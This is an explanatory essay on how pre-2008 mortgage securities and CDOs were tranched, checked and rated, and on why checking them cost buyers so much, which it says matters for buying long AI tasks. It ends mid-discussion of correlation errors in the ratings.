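# Structured-finance complexity and investors' reliance on credit ratings before 2008, compared with buying long AI tasks

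## How mortgages were turned into AAA-rated securities

Structured finance pools loans and sells investors claims on the loan payments, with some claims paid before others. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used it on an enormous scale to turn home loans, many of them to borrowers with poor credit records, into securities with the highest credit rating, AAA. They then repeated much the same process with the parts that had not been rated AAA. Most buyers relied on the ratings, a large share of which proved badly wrong when house prices fell.

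One explanation for investors' reliance on credit ratings is that the securities had so many layers that checking one properly could cost more than it would ever pay its owner, so hardly anyone did. If this is right, it is relevant to other markets, including the new market for long AI tasks. AI companies now sell autonomous work that would take a skilled person hours or days, and checking the result can use up much of what the buyer hoped to save. Whether the two cases are alike depends on details, starting with how a bank could turn risky mortgages into AAA bonds.

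### Pools, tranches and the order of losses

A lender makes mortgages and sells them. An arranging bank collects several thousand of them into a mortgage pool and moves the pool into a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the loans and pay out the cash they produce. The vehicle pays for the loans by selling bonds called mortgage-backed securities (MBS), whose holders are paid only from the homeowners' monthly payments. Citigroup Mortgage Loan Trust 2006-NC2, a deal that recurs in the literature, held 4,507 mortgages, according to Hardie and MacKenzie's *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (2014). The study draws on interviews with 90 people who worked in or around these markets.

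Banks cut the deal into tranches, slices with a fixed place in the order in which they bear losses. Without tranches, every bond would take an equal share of the pool and be about as risky as the average mortgage. Cash goes to the top tranche first and then to the next one down, an arrangement that bankers call the waterfall. The bottom tranche absorbs losses first, and the tranche above it loses nothing until the bottom one has lost everything. Investors in lower tranches get a higher rate of interest in return for the added risk.

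Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, then grade each tranche on the scale they use for ordinary corporate debt. The scale runs from AAA through AA and A to BBB, the lowest "investment grade" rating, and then to BB and below. The bottom tranche (the "equity") often has no rating. AAA is rare among companies. In 2010, only four American corporations held Moody's top rating, but in 2006 alone Moody's had given it to 9,029 mortgage securities. Both figures come from a statement, reproduced in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, from a 2010 hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the panel Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

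### The arithmetic with two loans

An example with two loans shows the reasoning behind creating AAA bonds from a pool of risky loans. Suppose each loan pays $1 or, with a 10% chance, nothing, and that the defaults are independent. Two claims are sold on the pair. The senior claim gets the first dollar that arrives, and the junior claim gets the second. The junior claim fails if either loan defaults, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The senior claim fails only if both default, which has a probability of 0.1² = 1%. The senior claim is therefore a tenth as likely to fail as either loan, even though the borrowers are no more reliable than before.

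The same method can be applied to the junior claims from two such pairs (four loans in all, still independent), creating a new senior and a new junior claim. The new senior claim fails only if both of the old junior claims fail, which happens 0.19² = 3.6% of the time. It is therefore safer than the original loans, even though each of the claims behind it fails 19% of the time. The new junior claim fails 34% of the time. A third round that pairs two of these gives a senior claim that fails 11.8% of the time, which is worse than a plain mortgage.

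Tranching redistributes the risk without removing any of it. The four loans should bring in $3.60 on average. The four claims now backed by them (two first-round seniors, one second-round senior and one second-round junior) have expected payments of $0.99, $0.99, $0.96 and $0.66, which also add up to $3.60. The safety of the senior claims depends on the loans defaulting independently. If the loans always defaulted together, every claim in every round would fail 10% of the time.

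The effect is stronger in bigger pools. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and colleagues (2011) use an example of 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing, again with a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche with a claim to the first $80 million. The tranche loses money only if at least 21 loans default, which has a probability of about 0.08% if defaults are independent. Arora and colleagues add that the tranche would still pay in full roughly 99.9% of the time if the true default rate were 15%, but this appears to be a mistake, since the binomial distribution gives about 93%. Using the corrected figure, a buyer who underestimates the default rate by five percentage points underestimates the senior tranche's chance of a shortfall by a factor of about eighty, even if defaults are independent.

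### From BBB back to AAA

The AAA tranches of an MBS sold easily. The lower ones could be hard to sell because their holders would be among the first to take losses. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report (2011), quotes a Credit Suisse banker, Joe Donovan, who told a conference that "we created the investor" because nobody would buy the BBB tranches at the prices on offer.

The investor was the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security backed by a pool of other debt securities, here mostly low-ranking MBS tranches. To create one, a second vehicle bought BBB tranches from many MBS and issued its own tranches against them, with their own waterfall. The bankers argued, and the agencies accepted, that BBB tranches from many deals, with borrowers in many regions, would seldom suffer losses at the same time. This was the two-loan argument on a larger scale. The top of such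 a CDO was often divided further, with a super-senior tranche ranking above a tranche that was already AAA.

Hardie and MacKenzie give typical proportions, adapted from a 2007 industry source, for an MBS made of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) and for a CDO made of BBB tranches. The dollar columns show these proportions for $1 billion of mortgages.

| Tranche | Share of the MBS | Amount | Share of the CDO | Amount, from the $30 million of BBB |
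|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-senior | none | none | 62% | $18.6 million |
| AAA | 81% | $810 million | 14% | $4.2 million |
| AA | 11% | $110 million | 8% | $2.4 million |
| A | 4% | $40 million | 6% | $1.8 million |
| BBB | 3% | $30 million | 6% | $1.8 million |
| Below BBB or unrated | 1% | $10 million | 4% | $1.2 million |

The CDO thus turns about $23 million of the $30 million in BBB tranches into securities rated AAA or better. This raises the AAA total only slightly, from 81% of the $1 billion mortgage pool to a little over 83%. CDOs mattered more because they gave banks a buyer for the lower slices of an MBS. Without a buyer, a bank had to keep those slices or stop making the deals. The FCIC found that CDOs came to buy "virtually all" of the BBB tranches and, by bidding up the price, drove out the investors who had bought them before.

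In these proportions, the BBB slice covers only 3% of the pool and has another 1% beneath it. Leaving aside the spare interest that deals also kept as a cushion, the slice starts to lose money when losses on the pool pass 1%, and it is wiped out at 4%. A CDO of such slices therefore owns assets that tend to pay either nearly everything or nearly nothing. If losses passed 4% in all of the underlying pools, the CDO's assets would all be worthless, and so would its super-senior tranche, along with its equity.

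### CDO-squareds and synthetic CDOs

Like the middle tranches of mortgage-backed securities, those of CDOs were hard to sell, and they too went into CDOs. According to the FCIC, arranging banks eventually sold most of them to the managers of other CDOs. A CDO whose pool consists of tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

A CDO-squared required mortgages worth many times its own value. On the proportions above, $1 billion of a CDO-squared that bought only BBB slices would need about $17 billion of CDOs, and those would need about $556 billion of mortgages. Lenders made $600 billion of subprime loans in all of 2006, according to the FCIC's *Graphics*. Actual CDO-squareds also bought A-rated slices, so the real ratio was less extreme, but the need for so many mortgages helps explain why bankers wanted raw material that did not depend on new home loans.

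A credit default swap is a contract that pays its buyer if a named security suffers losses, in return for a regular premium. A synthetic CDO owns few or no mortgage securities. Instead, it sells swaps on a list of MBS or CDO tranches and passes the premiums on to its investors, who lose money when the listed tranches do, much as if they had owned them. Hardie and MacKenzie point out that the volume is then limited only by how many people want to buy the swaps, whether to hedge or to bet on a fall. They examined the prospectus of Timberwolf I, a CDO-squared, and found that swaps made up 93% of its collateral. Several deals could sell swaps on the same BBB tranche, so a single set of defaults would cause losses to the investors in all of them.

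### Who did what

The Citigroup deal with the 4,507 mortgages shows most of the roles. The lender made the loans and sold them. Citigroup, as arranging bank, designed the tranches and found buyers, including Fannie Mae (the government-sponsored mortgage company), many international banks and many CDOs. One of the CDOs was Kleros Real Estate Funding III, which was arranged by the Swiss bank UBS and had Strategos Capital Management as its collateral manager. A collateral manager picks a CDO's assets and often trades them afterwards. Kleros III bought an A-rated tranche of the Citigroup deal and junior tranches of many other MBS. At least half of Kleros III's own tranches below AAA went into other CDOs.

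Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup's securities arm were the largest arrangers of CDOs. They carried some risk while they accumulated assets for a deal, usually over six to nine months, but they aimed to collect the fee and move on. Chris Ricciardi built Merrill's CDO business and later headed the company that owned Strategos. He told the FCIC that he did not track how CDOs performed after he underwrote them.

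CDO managers varied in how much control they had over the choice of collateral. An FCIC survey found that the bank sometimes gave the manager a ready-made portfolio to choose from, and that the equity investors, who had often started the deal, influenced the selection in many cases. The FCIC also reports that Merrill's CDOs frequently bought tranches of other Merrill CDOs. Some managers insisted that they picked their own collateral.

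The rating agencies helped shape the securities they rated. They set guidelines for the collateral and the size of each tranche, in close consultation with the arranging bank. The bank also chose and paid the agencies, an arrangement known as issuer-pays.

Buyers chose tranches according to how much risk they would accept. Hedge funds often bought the equity tranches, and other CDOs bought the middle ones. The most senior tranches were held by programmes that funded themselves with short-term debt and by the arranging banks, which often kept the super-senior tranches of their own deals. Some holders bought credit default swaps on their tranches, especially from the insurer AIG, and then considered the position nearly riskless. The arrangers, managers, agencies and swap sellers all earned fees that grew with the dollar volume of deals.

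### From the first CDO to the crisis

Drexel Burnham Lambert, an investment bank that specialised in junk bonds, assembled the first rated CDO from such bonds in 1987. Through the 1990s managers mostly filled CDOs with corporate and emerging-market debt. After 1998 Prudential Securities launched versions that mixed mobile-home loans, aircraft leases and mutual-fund fees with mortgages. When several of these performed badly in the early 2000s, the industry concluded that it had diversified too widely for managers to understand what they were buying. It turned to subprime and similar mortgage securities, which had performed well until then. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) shows how narrow the pools became. Home equity securities, a trade label that included subprime mortgage bonds, make up 54.7% of the assets of CDOs of this type, and about 75% of the CDOs consist of mortgages from 2005 and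 2006.

Sales of CDOs of all kinds rose from $69 billion in 2000 to around $500 billion in 2006. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of residential MBS and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the FCIC's preliminary staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. House prices rose for most of this time. In National Association of Realtors data obtained by the FCIC, the national figure for existing homes rose 67%, from $135,800 in the second quarter of 1998 to a peak of $227,100 in the second quarter of 2006.

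Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P began downgrading subprime mortgage-backed securities in bulk, and from August short-term lenders cut back lending to anyone who might be holding them. By the end of that year the market for asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on such assets, had shrunk by nearly $400 billion. Of the $869 billion of mortgage securities that Moody's had rated AAA in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded, according to the hearing statement reproduced by HuffPost.

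In 2008 the losses brought down large institutions. Bear Stearns collapsed in March, after its liquidity fell by $16 billion in four days. In September Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and the US government rescued AIG. The firms that lost the most on CDOs had helped to produce them. They included the arrangers Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and the guarantors AIG, Ambac and MBIA. In the FCIC's judgement, these firms had believed their own models. They had kept or guaranteed the tranches that everyone took to be safest. By January 2011, when the FCIC published its report, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their payments.

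## What it cost a buyer to check a mortgage security or a CDO

Commercial databases held details of mortgage-security deals and the loans behind them, but Hardie and MacKenzie argue that it cost buyers too much to use this information properly. The mortgages limit the income that everyone in the chain has to share, while each repackaging multiplies the number of loans behind a security. After enough repackaging, a full analysis costs more than the security pays, and they think CDOs had passed that point.

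Hardie and MacKenzie call this the "lemon-squeezing problem", to distinguish it from economist George Akerlof's 1970 lemons problem, in which sellers know more than buyers. Even a buyer who knew everything the seller knew would still have to work through it. As evidence, they point to the arranging banks' losses on their own CDOs. Some of these banks also owned mortgage lenders, but whatever they knew about the loans did not protect them.

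### Seven cents a mortgage

Hardie and MacKenzie give the example of an investor who borrows $100 million and buys the highest-yielding AAA tranche of a deal. The investor borrows at LIBOR, a benchmark for the rate at which banks lent to one another, and the tranche pays LIBOR plus a fixed margin, so the investor earns the margin whatever happens to interest rates. Dividing a year's margin, in dollars, by the number of mortgages behind the deal gives a rough annual budget for understanding each one.

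| | MBS | CDO | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin over LIBOR | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.30% |
| Annual return on $100 million | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Mortgages behind the deal | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19,600,000 |
| Return per mortgage | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

The MBS is the Citigroup deal from 2006, the CDO is an earlier member of the Kleros series, and the CDO-squared is Timberwolf I. From the first column to the last, the margin grows about fivefold and the number of mortgages grows more than 4,000-fold.

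Of these figures, only 4,507 is an actual count. Hardie and MacKenzie got 352,000 by multiplying 88 securities by an assumed 4,000 mortgages each, and 19.6 million by multiplying 56 CDOs by a rounded 350,000 mortgages each. They also describe CDO-cubeds, which held tranches of CDO-squareds, and give 98 million as the number of mortgages behind a CDO-cubed with 50 such tranches. This looks like a mistake, since 50 times 19.6 million is 980 million. Even 98 million is more than the number of mortgages then outstanding in the United States.

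The budget grows with the size of the holding and how long the investor keeps it. An investor who held $500 million for five years would have 25 times as much to spend, though for the CDO-squared that is still only $1.66 a mortgage. But the calculation uses the best-paid AAA tranche. The safest tranche of the Citigroup deal paid a margin of 0.04%, or about $9 a mortgage.

Real investors earned similarly little. Deutsche Bank reported earnings of €6 million on €6.3 billion of commitments supporting investments of this kind, a return of about 0.1%. The Dublin unit that brought down the German bank Sachsen LB earned 0.53% in 2005. Collateral managers collected at least $1.5 billion in fees between 2003 and 2007, which was at most 0.23% of the volume of CDOs.

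### What a valuation involved

Most people who analysed these securities in any detail used Intex, a commercial program that models cash flows. The arranging bank normally wrote the deal's waterfall into an Intex file. A prospective buyer loaded the file and entered assumptions about how many borrowers would default or repay early, how much of each bad loan the lender would recover and how soon, and where interest rates would go. Intex then calculated what the holder of a given tranche would receive under those assumptions. The buyer still had to judge how likely they were.

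One of Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees demonstrated a run of Intex on a single MBS tranche. He took about 20 seconds to enter simple fixed assumptions, and the internet version of the software took another 30 seconds to calculate. His bank's own servers would have taken less than ten seconds. In practice he would have entered a default rate and an interest rate for every month of the security's life, but he said the whole job would still take "minutes".

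A price depends on the whole range of possible futures, and a single run describes only one. The standard method is therefore a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws assumptions at random, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Interviewees wanted 100,000 runs for a rough price and a million or more for decent measures of risk. At ten seconds a run, 100,000 runs would take one computer about 12 days, or a hundred computers about three hours. Hardie and MacKenzie conclude that a large investor could afford to analyse an ordinary MBS.

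A CDO took far longer to check. The analyst had to choose suitable assumptions for each underlying MBS, which was slow, skilled work. Intex then had to calculate every MBS's cash flows from its individual loans and feed the results into the CDO's own waterfall. One interviewee would start a run for a single scenario in the evening and look at the results the next morning. If a run took eight hours, 100,000 of them would take 91 years on one computer. A large investment bank might have had a thousand machines in 2006, which would have needed at least 33 days for the rough price and 11 months for the million runs. No interviewee reported trying this. Analysts typically ran the scenario they thought most likely and perhaps three worse ones.

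CDO-squareds added another layer, and one interviewee refused to analyse them. Some CDOs also held tranches of each other, often because two managers had agreed to buy from one another. Interviewees called these "circles". Each CDO's cash flows depended on the other's, so even one Intex run was effectively impossible.

These timings come from a few people and are for the most laborious method. Many participants ignored the mortgages and inferred the behaviour of each MBS tranche from its credit rating. Goldman Sachs reportedly combined the two approaches on a "computer farm" in New Jersey, and an interviewee described the calculation as demanding but manageable. As far as Hardie and MacKenzie could tell, no other firm did this. A bank willing to pay for it could therefore do a useful analysis of a CDO, even if a full simulation was not possible.

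The bank where the interviewee gave his demonstration paid $1.5 million a year for Intex. At the margins in the table, an investor would need $625 million of the MBS tranche, or $375 million of the CDO tranche, to cover that fee. Hardie and MacKenzie think few European buyers used Intex because smaller investors couldn't spread the fee over hundreds of deals, as a big bank could.

### Changing pools and hurried sales

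Even a perfect analysis of a CDO could soon be out of date, because the collateral manager could keep trading the assets within limits set by the deal documents. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study of 727 CDOs, found that managers could usually keep reinvesting for up to five years. Many deals also had a "ramp-up" period of up to six months in which the manager was still filling the pool. Some investors who bought CDOs in 2005 ended up owning mortgages from 2006 and 2007, when lending standards were much worse.

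Buyers also had very little time. As the boom went on, banks cut the time they gave CDO managers to consider a BBB tranche of a new MBS from a week to a day or less. The managers had little choice but to accept the shorter deadlines, because these tranches were small and were seldom resold. Banks often sold every tranche of a new MBS in under four hours. One manager told Hardie and MacKenzie that his firm could do its Intex analysis "in an hour or two", which would be enough for some runs on one MBS but far too little for a full simulation. Short sellers, who bet on a fall in price, had more time and more to gain from careful work.

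After buying AAA tranches, banks held many of them on their trading books, where accounting rules required a new valuation every day. In late 2007 Citigroup told regulators that it had been leaving its AAA CDOs out when it calculated how much capital its trading book needed. The regulators told it to include them as soon as possible. To do so, Citigroup had to examine the individual mortgages, and the work took several months. The work covered a whole portfolio, so it does not show how long one CDO would have taken. But Citigroup was among the largest arrangers of CDOs and had every reason to hurry, and it still took far longer than the one day allowed for a routine valuation.

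### A billion pages, or four million

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated the same burden in pages. *Rethinking the financial network* (2009) assumes that an MBS prospectus has 200 pages and a CDO prospectus has 300. A diligent CDO buyer would also want to read the prospectuses of the 150 MBS behind it, for a total of 30,300 pages. For a CDO-squared holding tranches of 125 CDOs, Haldane's total was 1,125,000,300 pages.

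Haldane's figure of a billion pages is wrong because his formula multiplies the 300 pages of each CDO prospectus by the 30,000 pages of MBS prospectuses behind it, when it should add them. With his inputs, the correct total is 300 + 125 × (300 + 30,000), or about 3.8 million pages.

The correction affects his argument less than one might expect. At two minutes a page, a buyer could read the MBS prospectus in a working day, but would need about half a year of full-time work for the CDO and about 63 years for the CDO-squared. Reading would not have been enough anyway, because a prospectus describes a deal incompletely and is a poor basis for calculating its cash flows.

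### Overlapping pools and shared costs

The mortgage pools overlapped a great deal, but Haldane's page count and the return per mortgage are both calculated as if every pool were separate and one buyer did all the checking. The 19.6 million mortgages behind Timberwolf I would be nearly half of all American mortgages, so the estimate must count many of them more than once. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB-rated subprime bonds appeared 36,901 times in the 727 CDOs, either as assets or as the subject of credit default swaps. An analyst who had studied one of these bonds could therefore use that work six or seven times on average.

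Cordell and two colleagues did much of this work themselves, using models and prices from outside suppliers. For the 514 CDOs still active in March 2011, they identified 23,197 different securities, valued each one and ran the values through the CDOs' waterfalls in Intex. They valued almost an entire market this way, and concluded that the information was public and "knowable at any time".

The study is good evidence that tracing the layers was affordable if someone did it once for everybody, but weaker evidence that buyers could have foreseen the losses. By March 2011, 71% of the write-downs it estimates had already happened, and market prices gave a fair idea of the rest. The study also needed only one expected value for each security, while a buyer in 2006 would have wanted the range of outcomes.

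The most extreme figures also apply to a small part of the market. Cordell and colleagues count 48 CDO-squareds, worth $31 billion, compared with 727 CDOs, worth $641 billion. But they define a CDO-squared as having at least half its assets in other CDOs, and 628 of the 727 CDOs held at least some assets of this kind.

Before CDOs took over the market, specialist investors bought the lower tranches of an MBS. They earned enough to pay for a study of the electronic loan records and insisted on having time to do it. Buyers of the AAA tranches could rely on that work, so they shared the cost of checking without having to organise anything. The CDO managers who displaced the specialists accepted less time and a lower return.

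### What a sample could show

A buyer can estimate the average quality of the mortgages by inspecting a random sample. If a share *p* of the loans is defective and the buyer inspects *n* of them, the standard error of the estimated share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 28% defective and 2,000 inspected, this is about one percentage point. The number of loans in the pool hardly affects the error, so 2,000 inspections would work about as well for 19.6 million mortgages as for 352,000.

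Sampling reverses the result of the return-per-mortgage calculation. With 2,000 inspections, the investor with $100 million can spend $120 on each inspected loan for the MBS, $200 for the CDO and $650 for the CDO-squared, so the budget per loan rises with every repackaging. Hardie and MacKenzie partly accept this. They write that an investor did not need to follow every mortgage and could learn a lot from a clear picture of subprime lending in, say, California or Florida. But they maintain that an investor could form such a picture from the mortgages in an MBS and not from the far greater number behind a CDO.

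A CDO's value, though, depends on how many of its pools lose enough to wipe out their thin BBB tranches, so a buyer needs more than an average. Inspecting 400 loans in each of 88 pools would bring the budget back down to about $11 a loan. Inspecting loan files also could not show how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell, and a sample can mislead if lenders have misreported the facts in the files. Still, a buyer could have learned cheaply whether the loans met the standards the lender claimed to apply, and banks were already paying for this check.

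### What Clayton found, and who saw it

Clayton Holdings was the largest firm that reviewed mortgages for banks before the banks bought them from lenders. Its senior vice president, Vicki Beal, described the process to the FCIC in *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (2010). The bank chose a sample, generally 10% to 20% of the pool. Clayton's reviewers compared each file with the electronic data and graded the loan against the lender's guidelines and the bank's own tolerances. They did not check whether the documents were genuine. Clayton charged a standard fee per loan, regardless of what it found.

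Clayton reviewed about 900,000 loans for 23 investment banks in the 18 months to June 2007, and only 54% met the guidelines, according to American Banker's *MBS Due Diligence Files May Compound Banks' Legal Risks*. HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks, former Clayton exec says* reported that another 18% fell short in some way but were still eligible. The remaining 28%, or 255,802 loans, failed. HuffPost reported that the banks waived the objections to 100,653 of these, or 39%.

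The loans that nobody reviewed probably mattered more than the waivers, which attracted most of the attention. Suppose a bank took a random 10% sample of a pool the size of the Citigroup deal. Clayton would review 451 loans and fail 126, of which the bank would accept 49 and send back 77. About 1,136 of the 4,056 loans outside the sample would also have failed if reviewed, and the bank would buy them all. The share of failing loans in the pool would drop only from 28% to a little under 27%. Beal said that banks enlarged a sample after bad results only "on occasion".

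Lenders could also offer a rejected loan again in another pool. Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, told the FCIC about a "three strikes" rule under which a lender would offer a loan up to three times, in an exchange quoted in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010). In a comment on Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…* (2010), the law professor Adam Levitin calculated that if each bank samples 10% of a pool, a loan has a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of landing in all three samples.

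The 28% is an unreliable estimate of how many subprime loans were bad. Banks sometimes picked loans that already worried them, and Beal testified that Clayton usually did not know whether a sample was random. A loan could fail because an appraisal did not support the price of the house, but also because a document was missing or the debt was slightly over a limit. Beal also said that a passing grade did not mean a loan was likely to perform. When the FCIC published some of the reports, Clayton complained that analysts had misread them, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010). Still, a large share of the reviewed loans broke the lenders' and banks' own rules.

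Investors generally did not see any of this. Clayton's reports belonged to the banks, which used them to negotiate lower prices from lenders. Beal knew of no case of a bank passing the loan-level findings to investors or rating agencies, and to her knowledge no prospectus mentioned Clayton's work. Before the worst of the crisis, Johnson had complained that his firm's warnings had little effect. "In some cases we felt that we were potted plants," he told a reporter, whose article the mortgage blogger Tanta (2007) quoted that August. The FCIC later concluded in *All In* that the firms buying and securitizing loans had ignored their own due diligence.

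The banks had already paid for reviews of the loans and could have sent investors a summary for almost nothing, so the cost of checking is a poor excuse for keeping the findings from them. According to a Department of Justice document, the French bank Société Générale explained how it reviewed the loans in its presentation to potential investors for one such deal in 2006. It did not disclose that its employees had received information that a substantial number of the loans broke the lender's guidelines without adequate compensating factors.

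## How the securities were rated and why the ratings failed

Rating agencies sold ratings as a substitute for all this checking. S&P and Fitch rate a security by how likely it is to default. Moody's rates it by expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors would lose in a default.

Small differences in default risk separate the investment grades. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's estimates for corporate bonds, in which the share that default within ten years runs from 0.19% at AAA to 7.26% at BBB−, the lowest of the ten investment grades. An analyst who puts a bond's risk at 1% when it is 2% is about three grades off. An error of that size rarely matters much for a corporate bond, but it can matter a great deal for a tranche, because tranching magnifies small errors in assumptions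 about the underlying loans.

### From loan records to a AAA cushion

S&P rated an MBS by estimating how much protection each tranche would need to survive a disaster. For a AAA rating, the disaster was a return of the mortgage defaults of the Great Depression, according to *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011). Analysts started from the default rate expected in a benchmark pool of ordinary mortgages, then raised or lowered it for the pool they were rating. In MacKenzie's illustration, a disaster that caused 10% of the benchmark loans to default might cause defaults on 40% of the loans in a subprime pool with small deposits and little paperwork.

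If the lender recovers half of each bad loan, defaults of 40% mean losses of 20%, so the AAA tranche needs a cushion equal to 20% of the pool. Most of this cushion came from the tranches below it. The rest came from spare interest and from putting more loans into the pool than the bonds required.

From the mid-1990s the agencies used statistical models to make the adjustment for each pool. The models estimated the relative risk of each mortgage from facts such as the borrower's FICO score, a standard American measure of creditworthiness, and the size of the loan compared with the price of the house. The agencies fitted the models to large databases of past payments, which covered only one recession since subprime lending had become big business. House prices rose throughout that recession. Late payments on subprime loans doubled within six months in 2000, yet most investors lost nothing,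 even in BBB tranches.

This method used the disaster scenario, rather than an explicit measure, to account for how far mortgages would default together, since a depression hits every borrower at once. The agencies also required a bigger cushion for pools concentrated in one region, so lenders spread their pools across the country as widely as they could.

### Treating a tranche as a company

An agency could in principle have rated a CDO the same way, by merging the loan records of all the underlying MBS and applying the Depression scenario to them all. MacKenzie found no case of anyone doing this, and his interviewees thought it barely feasible. He argues that a CDO made of BBB tranches would probably not have had a large AAA tranche under this method, because most of the BBB tranches would have stopped paying in the scenario.

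At all three agencies, a separate department rated CDOs. It used its colleagues' MBS ratings and treated each MBS tranche as if it were a corporate bond, an approach traders called the "bond method". The method required each tranche's chance of default, an estimate of how much investors would recover after a default, and a correlation between tranches. For the chance of default, S&P took the rate for corporate bonds with the same rating and scaled it down, because mortgage securities had defaulted less often.

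Hardie and MacKenzie report that S&P's software could run 500,000 simulations of a CDO in less than a minute on a standard computer, because the simulations did not model the underlying mortgages. At the peak in 2006, Moody's was rating more than two new CDOs every working day, and it reportedly did not even subscribe to Intex.

MacKenzie's main objection is that the MBS and CDO departments both gave credit for the same diversification. The MBS department had already taken into account that a pool held thousands of borrowers in many states. The remaining risk in a BBB tranche was mostly that something would hurt all of them, such as a national fall in house prices. The CDO department then assumed that combining a hundred such tranches would spread the risk again, as it would with the debts of a hundred companies in different industries. Combining debts reduces risk when each company can fail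 for its own reasons, such as bad management, but an MBS tranche has very little risk of its own left to spread.

### What correlation does to two loans

The two-loan example from earlier shows how much depends on correlation. Each loan has a 10% chance of default, and the senior claim fails only if both default. The default correlation *r* is 0 if the defaults are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The chance that both loans default is

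0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

| Default correlation *r* | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two failure rates always add up to 20%, so correlation changes who bears the losses but not the average loss. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the senior claim's risk.

The agencies' software used a different correlation from *r*. It relied on a Gaussian copula, a method that gives each asset a hidden score drawn from a bell curve and counts the asset as defaulting if its score falls below a threshold. For a 10% chance of default, the threshold cuts off the lowest tenth of the curve. The user sets the correlation between the scores, which is always higher than *r* unless both are 0 or 1, because two scores can move together without both falling below the threshold. For the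 two loans, a score correlation of 0.3 gives an *r* of about 0.13, and the senior claim fails 2.2% of the time. A score correlation of 0.8 gives an *r* of about 0.51 and a failure rate of 5.6%.

### Why S&P used 0.3, and the experiment that found 0.8

S&P used a score correlation of 0.3 for any two securities backed by the same type of loan, and Moody's used a similar figure. S&P had first chosen 0.3 for companies in the same industry when it built its software in 2001, with few corporate defaults to estimate the correlation from. An interviewee told MacKenzie that S&P chose 0.3 partly because it gave similar results to the rules of thumb it replaced. S&P then used the same number for mortgage securities, which had defaulted even less often than companies.

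S&P's correlation assumption of 0.3 looked cautious at the time. One estimate put the correlation between losses on pairs of American mortgage pools at 0.06 for 1995 to 2002. Subprime mortgage securities also made up only perhaps a third of the mixed assets in early CDOs, so the correlation among them mattered less. By 2004 their share was often three-quarters or more, and S&P was still using 0.3. Fitch used 0.55 for subprime securities, but its software simulated one year at a time and reset the surviving assets each year, so the higher number may not have produced stricter ratings.

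Around 2006, specialists at one agency tested the assumption out of what one of them called "intellectual curiosity". They simulated pools of mortgages with a correlation between loans of 0.3 to 0.4, chosen to match the usual ratings of MBS tranches. They recorded which BBB tranches defaulted in each run and calculated how often those tranches failed together. The score correlation between the tranches was about 0.8.

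Suppose a large CDO holds BBB tranches that each have a 5% chance of becoming worthless, and its super-senior tranche loses money once more than 38% of them have done so. By a simple calculation, this happens about 0.6% of the time with a correlation of 0.3 and about 4.6% of the time with a correlation of 0.8. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made these CDOs unprofitable to create.

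The experimenters were not responsible for rating CDOs of mortgage securities. They thought their method was simplistic, never wrote it up and did not pursue it. Their 0.8 is therefore a rough estimate that MacKenzie knows about only from interviews. One interviewee told Hardie and MacKenzie that people in the market widely understood 0.3 to be far too low, but that it was much less clear whether the right figure was 0.5, 0.7 or even 0.8.

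### Small errors and large downgrades

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to measure how errors grow from one layer to the next. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and a recovery of half its value if it did. They cut every pool into a junior tranche that bore the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche that bore the next 6%, and a senior tranche. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second-layer security and cut it at the same points. They call this a CDO-squared, but it has the same structure as a CDO made of MBS tranches.

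On these assumptions, the first-layer middle tranche received the lowest investment-grade rating, and everything above the bottom 6% of the second layer received AAA. Coval and colleagues then changed the bonds' chance of default and re-rated all the tranches. The table shows the resulting ratings without pluses and minuses.

| Tranche | 5% default (baseline) | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
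| First layer, middle | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
| First layer, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| Second layer, middle | AAA | BBB | off the scale | off the scale |
| Second layer, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

When the default rate doubled to 10%, the second-layer middle tranche lost half of its expected payments, while the first-layer senior tranche, which had started with the same rating, lost 0.01%. The second-layer senior tranche kept its AAA rating at a 10% default rate but fell to B at 12.5%, so investors relying on the rating would have had almost no warning.

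Coval and colleagues also raised the "default correlation" within each pool from 0.20 to 0.60, and the second-layer middle tranche lost a quarter of its expected payments. The term "default correlation" seems to be wrong here. They report that the first-layer middle tranche suffers losses 2.07% of the time at the baseline, but a correlation of 0.20 between bonds' scores would give about 9%, and a true default correlation of 0.20 would give more. Their figures match almost exactly if 0.20 is the weight of the common factor in each bond's score, which makes the correlation between two scores 0.2², or 0.04. Their test therefore appears to raise the score correlation from 0.04 to 0.36. This makes their result more worrying, because 0.36 is within the range that the agency's experimenters used for ordinary mortgages.

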